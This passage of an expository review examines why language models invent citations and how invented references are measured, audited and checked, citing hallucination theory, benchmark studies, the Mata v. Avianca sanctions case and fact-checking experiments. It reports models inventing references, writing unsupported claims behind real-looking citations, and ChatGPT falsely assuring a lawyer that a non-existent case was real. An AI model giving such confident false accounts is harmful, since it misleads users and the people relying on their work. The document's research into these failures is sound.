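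The same figures suggest that the models recalled some references in full. When asked for five references, the best model got the authors right in 16.0 per cent, the title in 45.8, the year in 43.0, the venue in 39.8 and the identifier in 54.9. If these successes were independent, all five details would be right in about 0.7 per cent of references, but 10.5 per cent were entirely right. So the model's lists apparently mixed real works with invented ones, and a reader couldn't tell which were which.

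### Generating and judging

Kalai and colleagues turn this account into a theorem. They build on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which covered facts that nobody could infer from the training data. In the newer work, they compare generating a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, and show that a well-calibrated model that judges validity badly must also be bad at generating valid statements.

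Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors, and suppose that the training text contains no errors at all. Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors drawn at random from $E$. Any language model can take this test. We count it as answering "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Then

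$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of the test that it gets wrong. The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up.

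The factor of two comes from the mix of items in the test. If the model accepts an error, it must give that error a probability above $1/|E|$ and so would generate it at least that often, but the error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. If the model rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement too little probability. A well-calibrated model gives the rejected statements, taken together, about as much probability as they have in real text. The valid ones among them can't account for much of this because each gets so little, so the rest must go to errors.

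There are 364 wrong dates for every correct birthday. If a perfectly calibrated model misjudged 10 per cent of the items in a test on birthdays, it would generate wrong birthdays at least 19.7 per cent of the time.

For arbitrary facts, the argument leads to the minimum described earlier, which depends on the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues rely here on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 sightings and 50 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5 per cent. In the same way, the share of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many questions will concern facts that don't appear in it at all. In their idealised setting, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

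$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, $|E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and $N$ is the number of training examples. With 364 wrong dates, a hundred million examples and 20 per cent of them appearing once, the minimum is about 18 per cent, less $\delta$.

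A model could avoid all these errors by always replying "I don't know", but a calibrated model can't do this. People who write about somebody's birthday usually give the date, so a model that matches their text will also give one, even for a person whose birthday it has never seen.

### Marks for guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance where its base version would guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

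Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of guessing the right answer. Under right-or-wrong grading the guess is worth 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, it is worth

$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times(-3)=-2.6$$

and the model does better to decline. With this penalty, a guess pays only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. The chance of guessing a whole reference is usually far below that.

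A developer who compares models by accuracy alone can therefore prefer the one that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent incorrectly. If a correct answer earns a point and an error loses one, o4-mini averages −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini averages −0.05.

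In the published version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether grading also affects which improvements look worthwhile. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy, from 71 to 61 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the procedure. When the researchers stated a one-point penalty for wrong answers in the question and applied it in the scoring, the same procedure raised every model's score.

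The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how far developers have acted on it. Developers can see error rates as well as accuracy, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which often declines to answer.

### Assumptions and objections

The theorem applies to calibrated models, which in practice means base models. It doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to any question these couldn't answer and never hallucinate. A trained assistant can also depart from calibration, and ideally it would. The theorem assumes error-free training text, and errors there would presumably lead to more errors in the output.

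A more serious problem is that the theorem may not apply to references. The version about facts that appear once assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. References are less arbitrary, because one can partly guess the venue, and even the authors, from the title. They may not be rare either. Kalai and colleagues observe that people publish work to publicise it, so an article tends to appear on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. If few references appear only once, the theorem sets a minimum error rate near zero, which is consistent with the many errors that models make in references but doesn't explain them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models make these errors because a neural network is a poor way to store such information, compared with a database of publications built from the same text.

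This counts against the simple explanation that models invent references because most works are rare. The explanation may still partly hold for the details of a reference. An article's title may appear widely on the web while its full author list does not, because writers often shorten the list to one name and "et al."

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the original framework of Kalai and Vempala contains no notion of truth in the ordinary sense. In that framework, a fact is anything the source of the documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, whether or not the statement is true. The newer version starts from a set of errors, which can be real falsehoods, and assumes that the training text has none. Both versions concern the probabilities a model gives to texts. They can explain why a model without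 the right reference produces a wrong one, but some other part of the network might still register that the reference is a guess.

### How often models invent references on request

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the recent test that covers the most models, reported in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without web search. They looked for each title in four bibliographic indexes and reviewed the near matches by hand. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4 per cent named a work the researchers could not find, and 14.9 per cent were correct in every field they checked.

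The models varied widely around this average. Ministral 3B, a very small model, invented 98.4 per cent of its references. Claude Opus 4.8 invented the fewest, 10.2 per cent, but it declined to answer about half the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3 per cent were invented. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most entirely correct references, at 54.6 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 at 48.1 per cent. Across the five models released in 2026, inventions made up 35.3 per cent of responses. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, found a similar spread, from 14.23 to 94.93 per cent, when they asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science.

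These tests are difficult in some ways and easy in others. Topaz and colleagues asked for a complete reference, which discourages a vague but honest answer. In 50 of their 69 passages, the missing reference was one they had already identified as fabricated, so there may have been no obvious work to supply. But they accepted any real article, even if it didn't support the passage.

Two of their results bear on rarity. When a model named a real article and gave a working identifier, it almost always got the journal and year right (97.1 and 95.8 per cent), but the list of authors was right only 51.7 per cent of the time. Typically the first author was correct and the others were invented. We would expect this if training text repeats first authors far more often than their co-authors. The second result is that in every family of models they tested, the smallest model named the fewest real articles.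 The figure was 2.2 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 36.5 per cent for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. If a company trains its large and small models on much the same text, the capacity to store that text must matter too. The study was not designed to separate size from other differences, so this is only suggestive.

A better model can still give users more invented references. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families on research-level mathematics, without internet access. The newer models cited far more, so the number of false references per response rose in every pair, even where the share of references that were false did not. The paper conjectures that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, and that the models keep citing when the tools are gone. If so, some invented references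 come from a habit that made sense in training, when the model could search. One could test this by comparing models from the same base with and without that training.

### The audit of 2.5 million papers

Tests that ask models for references measure what the models produce before anyone has checked it. To estimate how many invented references get past authors, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from three preprint servers, where authors post papers without waiting for peer review.

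Their software looked up the title of each reference in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1 per cent of them. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources, such as news articles, and corrected titles the software had misread. This left 1.54 per cent without a match. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

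A title without a match may still be real, because it may contain a misprint or belong to an obscure work that no database lists. The share of such titles stayed roughly constant until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues counted only the excess above that earlier share. If 1.0 per cent of references had no match before and 1.4 per cent have none now, they would attribute 0.4 per cent of references to language models, without identifying which ones.

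| Source | References examined | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences and law) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10 per cent sample of papers) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

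If the trends continued to the end of 2025, these four sources would contain 146,932 invented references from that year alone. Most of the affected papers have only a few. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. Extreme cases are unusual, such as a paper on urinary surgery in which Topaz and colleagues had earlier found that 18 of 30 references were fabricated.

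The steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT and well after researchers had started using chatbots to polish their prose. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause was AI research assistants that find and insert citations automatically. That would be evidence against the idea that search tools will solve the problem, although some authors may have used a chatbot with search switched off.

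Screening catches only a minority of invented references. arXiv's moderators don't audit reference lists, but the papers they reject for other reasons have a higher rate of invented references, about 2.2 per cent by August 2025. Even so, an estimated 78.8 per cent of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed moderation. The researchers also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3 per cent of the invented references were still there.

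Peer review was never a very good filter for invented references. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7 per cent of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 41.5 per cent of authors admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them.

### What the excess can be blamed on

The audit gives an estimate for a whole body of papers. It can't show that a given reference was invented or identify the model that produced it. The estimate also assumes that the share of unmatched references would not have changed without language models. A surge of careless publishing for other reasons would also raise that share. A delay before databases list the newest works might too, though the final search in Google Scholar should have found many of those works.

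Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that language models are the main cause. Papers whose wording shows stronger signs of AI assistance contain more invented references, and the two are moderately correlated across arXiv subfields (r = 0.44). By itself this evidence is weak, since an author in a hurry may both use a chatbot and copy references carelessly.

The names in the references are better evidence. Compared with real citations from the same month and field, invented ones were 22.2 per cent less likely to name anyone with a publication record. When they did name a real researcher, that person had on average 68.8 per cent more publications and 58.3 per cent more citations than the researchers in real references. Misprints wouldn't favour well-known researchers, but a process that fills in names according to how often they appear in a field would.

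The estimate is probably too low. The software checked only titles, so it missed references with real titles but false authors. The researchers also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented title would count as real if several papers had copied it.

### References assembled from real ones

Researchers in a few fields have checked suspicious references one at a time, which avoids the need for a baseline. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the main conferences in computational linguistics. Software picked out 2,950 papers with doubtful references, and the researchers then searched for the cited works. They found at least one non-existent reference in 20 papers from 2024 and in 275 from 2025, or 2.59 per cent of that year's papers. At the last conference of 2025 the figure was 3.7 per cent. These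 are minimums, because the software checked only certain kinds of reference.

Manual checking was essential, because only about 5 per cent of papers in which software had flagged a single reference turned out to contain an invented one. Xu and colleagues also needed manual checks for papers on AI and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and after about a month's work a team of 16 judged 739 of the flagged references invalid. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89 per cent from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61 per cent in 2025. The first figure includes years before ChatGPT, which suggests that people were already publishing untraceable references without chatbots.

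In computing education, Denny and colleagues checked references from papers published since 2021 and counted only those with verifiably false details. They found 30 such references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the SIGCSE symposium, the number of these references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3 per cent of papers had at least one.

Only 13 of the 30 were invented outright. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, so a check of titles alone would pass them. All 17 listed at least one false author, and seven also listed at least one correct author. One of the 17 gives the correct title, venue and identifier of a 2023 article, "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", but credits it to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox, three prominent researchers in the field who didn't write it.

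Identifiers can be wrong in the same way. Topaz and colleagues describe a model that gave the exact title of a study of fatty tissue and heart disease, but the identifier of a paper on orthodontics. One reference that Sakai and colleagues found has an identifier ending in 12345, which has the right form but happens to belong to someone else's paper.

These partly correct references make it harder to describe what the model lacked. A model that produces the right title, venue and identifier has clearly stored a good deal about the article, but it fills in author names that it hasn't stored. The reader gets no more warning of the error than with a wholly invented reference, even though the model had more information.

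Not every false reference in print comes directly from a model. Sakai and colleagues warn against penalising authors for a single false reference, because they may have copied it from Google Scholar or a reference manager that already contained the error. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because papers cite them. Future models may learn these entries as facts, and would then be repeating their training text rather than guessing. Topaz and colleagues found little sign of this in the models they tested. When given passages that had contained a fabricated reference in print, the models rarely reproduced it, and the identifiers matched in only 0.1 per cent of cases. Models that invented a reference generally produced a new one.

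## Can a language model check a citation?

Some conferences now use software to catch invented references before publication. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that the machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automatic reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected without review the papers confirmed to contain invented references. Checking a citation with a language model involves three separate questions: whether the cited work exists, whether the citation gives its details correctly, and whether the work supports the claim.

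To show that a work exists, one only has to find it. Showing that a work doesn't exist is harder, because a search that finds nothing may have missed it. Checking a citation's details requires a reliable record to compare them with, such as the publisher's page. Of the three checks, only checking whether the work supports the claim it is cited for requires reading it, often closely, because a paper on the right subject may have reached the opposite conclusion.

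A model without a search tool has to rely on what it stored in training, which can't settle whether an obscure work exists. The model has probably stored nothing about a real paper that only two people have cited, just as it has stored nothing about an invented one. Failing to recognise a work is good evidence that it doesn't exist only if the model would have recognised it had it been real. That condition holds for a supposed Jane Austen novel called *Pride and Patience*, but not for most conference papers or anything published after the training cutoff.

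### "Is Varghese a real case"

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases that would help, and in March 2023 a colleague filed a brief citing several that didn't exist. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real. According to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), ChatGPT replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

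Schwartz first implied that ChatGPT had misled him with its assurances, but later said that he asked it only after the court had threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer. He also admitted that he had looked for *Varghese* himself and couldn't find it. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

ChatGPT also produced part of the text of *Varghese*, and the citations in it contain all three kinds of error. *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.* does not exist. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real Supreme Court decision from 1996, but *Varghese* attributes it to a lower court in 2008. *Varghese* gives the correct name and citation for *In re Rimstat* but uses it in a discussion of bankruptcy, although the case is about penalties for misconduct by lawyers.

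ChatGPT couldn't have stored any facts about *Varghese*, because the case didn't exist. But this doesn't explain why its answer was yes. Perhaps nothing in the model distinguished *Varghese* from a real case, or perhaps something did, but the answer to a yes-or-no question didn't reveal it.

### Asking who wrote it

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used a less direct question. They asked a model several times, in separate sessions, who wrote a given work. The names should stay the same if the model has stored them and vary if it is guessing. Detectives are advised to interview witnesses separately and ask open questions for a similar reason, because people who are making something up find it harder to agree on the details. In one of the paper's examples, a model confirms that "Communication Complexity and Applications: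 A Survey" exists, but names three authors in one session and two entirely different ones in another.

The researchers asked each of six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as real if a web search for its exact words found anything. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8 per cent of its 1,000 titles. They then asked each model three times who wrote each work, and had the same model estimate how much the answers overlapped.

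For GPT-4, a randomly chosen real title had a higher overlap score than a randomly chosen invented one about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Asking GPT-4 ten times whether the work existed did about equally well. For the older model that ChatGPT used at the time, asking for authors worked better than asking whether the work existed, which was the kind of question Schwartz asked. Neither method was effective for the weakest models.

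The test fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test can also reject a real work if the model has stored its title but not its authors.

Agrawal and colleagues concluded that hallucination isn't entirely a training problem, because a model can help expose its own inventions when questioned differently. This is evidence of an unused signal, but the signal indicates whether the model has stored a paper's author list, which isn't quite the same as whether the paper exists. The two probably coincided in this experiment partly because the models had chosen the titles themselves. A model that can name a real paper has stored at least its title, so there is a good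 chance it has also stored the author list. Somebody else's reference list may include many real papers that the model has never stored, and the test would treat them as inventions.

### Newer models, still from memory

Kim and colleagues gave twelve newer models lists of references that somebody else had compiled. Their main test contains 1,119 references, somewhat more than half of which have invented or altered details. The real ones come mostly from machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Without a search tool, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91 per cent of the bad references but also flagged 15 per cent of the real ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught the same share but flagged 70 per cent of the real ones.

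Almost every model did worst on references with another paper's author list or a title that was one or two words off. These look normal, so a model can detect the errors only by comparing the references with the record.

Several models were also more likely to reject real papers that were recent. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41 per cent of the real references in the main test, but 76 per cent of those from 2024 and 2025. Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which have later training cutoffs, did about as well on the recent papers as on the older ones. This may be because they are better at judging unfamiliar references, or because they had seen the recent papers in training. The researchers couldn't fully separate the two explanations.

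In 2023 ChatGPT said an invented court case was real, while some of these newer models reject papers that exist. One would expect both errors from a model that can't tell whether a citation is real but answers anyway. Which error it tends to make then depends on how readily it says yes. Changing only the wording of the instructions changed a model's rate of false alarms by 10 to 37 percentage points.

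### Looking references up

Agrawal and colleagues noted that searching publication indexes would detect invented references more accurately than their method, which relies on the model's memory. Many later tools search such indexes. The one in *Hallucination Detector* (2026), for example, combines a language model with searches of Semantic Scholar.

But a model can draw the wrong conclusion from a search. Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 make up to five lookups per reference in the CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv databases. It caught 97 per cent of the bad references, up from 84 per cent, but it also flagged 48 per cent of the real ones. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although real papers are often missing from one of them.

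A stricter procedure worked much better. An ordinary program with fixed rules checked each reference first and passed only the doubtful ones to a language model that could look them up. With Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the procedure caught 99 per cent of the bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of the real ones. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the researchers developed the program alongside the test.

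They also found that the ranking of checkers depended on whether a real work with wrong details counts as a hallucination. If it doesn't, the program alone does better than the combination. Conferences haven't agreed on a definition, and if a checker outputs only "hallucinated", an editor can't tell whether the work doesn't exist or the year is wrong.

### A good checker with mostly false alarms

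Nearly all references are real, so a checker that wrongly flags even a small share of them can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a checker catches 95 per cent of invented references and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real ones. If 40 of 10,000 references are invented, roughly the rate estimated for arXiv in August 2025, the checker will catch 38 of them. It will also flag 498 of the 9,960 real references. Only about 7 per cent of the 536 flagged references will be invented.

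In general, if a share $p$ of references is invented, and a checker catches a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the real ones, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

If $p$ is 0.004 and $d$ is 0.95, $f$ must be about 0.4 per cent for half the alarms to be correct. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because a program that approved every reference would be 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with 95 per cent for the checker in the example.

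The same calculation works for the checkers in Kim and colleagues' test, if we assume that their error rates would carry over to ordinary papers:

| Checker | Invented references caught, of 40 | Real references flagged, of 9,960 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 19 | 498 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 36 | 1,534 |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 33 | 4,094 |
| GPT-5.1 with lookups | 39 | 4,761 |
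| Program, then Sonnet 4.6 with lookups | 40 | 369 |

A test that uses only invented references can't show whether a checker also rejects real ones. *Hallucination Detector* evaluates its tool on 100 references that experts had already confirmed as invented, so a tool that flagged everything would catch all 100. *CiteAudit* (2026), which includes genuine references, found that existing checkers often struggled to catch the invented ones without also rejecting real ones.

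A checker with many false alarms can still save work. In the example, the editor has to look up 536 references instead of 10,000, and only 2 of the 9,464 that pass are invented. A second check of the flagged references also helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would leave 36 correct alarms and about 25 false ones. But two models working from memory may well make mistakes on the same obscure papers. An alarm shouldn't be enough to reject a paper, because it amounts to an accusation against a named author and will usually be wrong.

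### Failing to find the source

When a chatbot with a search tool gives a bad citation, it may have failed to find the right source, or it may have found the source and misreported it. In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested only whether AI search tools could find the source. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes how the researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which Google listed the original among its first three results, so the task was easy for an ordinary search engine.

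The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Of Grok 3's 200 links, 154 led to error pages, and it often invented the address even when it had identified the article correctly. It may have composed addresses in the usual format instead of copying them from search results, though the test couldn't show this.

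Some publishers had blocked the tools' software from reading their sites, which may explain why a tool couldn't find an article but not why it named the wrong one. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, because they declined to answer less often. The researchers ran each query only once, and AI companies have since replaced the models they tested, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

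### Failing to read it

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system that gives a model medical questions, splits each answer into statements and checks whether the sources the model cited support them. The researchers tested seven models on 800 questions, which gave 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of answers contained at least one statement that the sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements lacked support.

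Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an earlier round of the project, in which one kind of failure occurred without the other. Four of the five models often gave web addresses that didn't work. The fifth, GPT-4 with web search, didn't have this problem, but up to 30 per cent of its statements had no support in the sources it cited. In one answer, it wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, and cited a source that concluded the opposite. In another, it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for one type of defibrillator and cited a page that discussed only the other type.

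Missing information doesn't explain these errors well, because the model had found the relevant pages. It could probably also compare a statement with a source, since the researchers used GPT-4 as the judge. Doctors reviewed hundreds of the same pairs of statements and sources, and GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than they agreed with one another. So GPT-4 could often recognise an unsupported statement when that was its only task, but GPT-4 with search kept writing such statements. The model seems to have an ability that it doesn't use, although judging one statement at a time is also easier than writing a whole answer.

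A statement can be true even if its citation doesn't support it, because a model may take a correct statement from its training data and then attach a page on the same subject. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model with retrieval and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. Readers naturally assume that a writer got the information from the cited source, but this may not be true of a model.

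The newest tests show the same gap between finding a source and representing it correctly. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports by 14 models working as research agents, which search the web repeatedly before they write. For 12 of the models, more than 94 per cent of links worked, and for all the leading models, over 80 per cent of links led to relevant pages. But nearly half of the specific claims may have lacked support in the cited sources. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that a claim is correct.

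When their only task is to judge whether a source supports a claim, current models do far better than chance, but not well enough for an editor to rely on the verdict without reading the source. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models on a deliberately difficult set in which only 18.4 per cent of the claims were supported. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of approved claims that are supported with the share of supported claims that the model approves. A perfect judge would score 1, and one that approved everything would score about 0.31. The models scored between 0.65 and 0.75, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. They were better at judging whether a source was relevant, where the top score was 0.91.

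### Papers that journals have withdrawn

A citation can pass all three checks and still mislead if the journal has retracted the paper. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, recommends asking whether a source is adequate for the purpose, as well as whether it exists and supports the claim. A paper's text usually doesn't show that it was later retracted, so the model has to have learned of the retraction in training or look it up.

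In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three models without web access on 161 retracted papers that had received a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. Thelwall gave each model a paper's title and abstract and asked whether the paper had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B answered yes for 18 per cent of the papers, Gemma 3 27B for 16 per cent and DeepSeek R1 70B for 12 per cent.

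The models had evidently learned something about retractions, because they wrongly claimed one in only 28 of about 49,000 answers about unretracted papers. They also tended to recognise the same retracted papers, including 14 that all three identified. If their answers had been independent, the expected number would have been about 0.5. But the reasons they gave for retractions were often wrong. Gemma, for example, correctly identified a retracted paper on superconductivity but attributed the retraction partly to fabricated data, which the journal's notice didn't mention.

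When the models said that a paper had not been retracted, they often explained that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction. Thelwall takes this as a sign that they had only scanned the text they were given. If so, the models may have stored information about some of the retractions they missed but failed to use it. But the instruction in the prompt was to answer "from its title and abstract", which may have encouraged them to ignore anything else. Repeating the test without those words would help show how much they had stored.

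Another test produced far more false alarms. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that researchers gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions, fifty were papers of his that had not been retracted, and the rest were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18 per cent of Boldt's unretracted ones. They may have relied partly on his name, which would also help explain why Thelwall's models, which weren't given author names, produced so few false alarms.

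Language models seldom mention retractions unprompted. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall and four colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They also asked about specific claims from retracted papers. According to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, ChatGPT endorsed the claims to some degree almost two-thirds of the time and called them false only 1 per cent of the time. Some of those claims may be true, since a journal can retract a paper whose conclusion is correct. But someone who relies on the paper as evidence needs to know about the retraction, and a tool that only compares the claim with the paper's text will report that the paper supports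 it.

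## How well do language models fact-check claims?

A citation names the source to check, but fact-checking usually starts from a claim with no source, such as a politician's remark or the caption of a viral picture. The checker has to find evidence, weigh it and reach a verdict. A model can fail at any of these steps, so we can't tell from a low score whether it lacked the facts or misjudged them. The most informative experiments give the model the evidence and examine the errors that remain.

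### Six grades of truth

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated. PolitiFact's six grades are "True", "Mostly True", "Half True", "Mostly False", "False" and "Pants on Fire", which is for claims that are both false and ridiculous. Each model received a claim and the name of the person or account that made it, and had to choose a grade or answer "not enough information", which earned no credit. The main comparison covers 6,137 claims.

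The researchers scored the models by macro F1, the average of a model's F1 scores for the six grades. The F1 for a grade is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of the model's uses of that grade that match PolitiFact's and $R$ is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model matches. One model was almost always right when it answered "Pants on Fire", but it gave that grade to only 64 per cent of the claims that PolitiFact did, so its F1 for the grade was 0.78.

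Macro F1 counts every grade equally, so a model can't score well by giving only the common ones. A program that always answered "False" would agree with PolitiFact on 31 per cent of the claims, more than the 27 per cent for GPT-4o from memory. But the program's macro F1 would be only 0.08, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4o.

| Model | From memory | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
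| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| o1 (a reasoning model) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 to 0.44 |

Answering from memory, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal but did not help Google's, which almost never linked to a page and so may not have found anything useful.

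The largest gains came from adding summaries of PolitiFact's own articles to the prompt. For each claim, software retrieved the three, six or nine most similar summaries from a database. GPT-4o reached 0.90 this way, and 0.92 when it could also search the web.

The scores from memory understate how well the models tell truth from falsehood. A model that answers "False" to a "Pants on Fire" claim has recognised that the claim is false, but its answer is marked wrong, just as "True" would be. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 was right about nearly 70 per cent of PolitiFact claims when it only had to choose between true and false. The middle grades also depend on an editor's judgement of how much a claim leaves out, so two careful people who agreed on the facts could still disagree about whether a remark was half true or mostly false.

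### Evidence that includes the verdict

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by "whether they have access to the right information in the first place". Their results would be strong evidence for this if the summaries had not all ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. The right summary was among the top six for 98 per cent of the claims, so a program that identified it and copied the verdict would have been right nearly every time without weighing any evidence.

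So the high scores show that models can use a published verdict, which is useful, but not that they can reach one themselves. The scores with web search are affected in the same way to a lesser degree, because GPT-4o with search linked to the matching PolitiFact article for 46 per cent of the claims.

Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, never scored above 0.44, although it received the same summaries as the others. Those summaries included the verdict, so the model only had to copy it, but it still gave the wrong grade more often than not.

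To test whether a model judges claims or copies the fact-checkers' verdicts, researchers could delete the verdicts, or swap them and see whether the model's answers follow the verdicts or the evidence. DeVerna and colleagues did neither. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025), which also used PolitiFact claims, excluded well-known American fact-checking sites from the search results, along with snippets containing words such as "debunk". But this left 667 claims with no evidence. For many political claims, the fact-check may be the only page that collects the relevant evidence.

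### Evidence without the verdict

All 15 models date from 2024 or early 2025. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on newer models. They took 300 real claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset in which annotators broke professional fact-checks down into questions and answers. Each model read a claim's questions and answers, mixed with some written for other claims, but did not see the verdict or the reasons for it. It then had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient.

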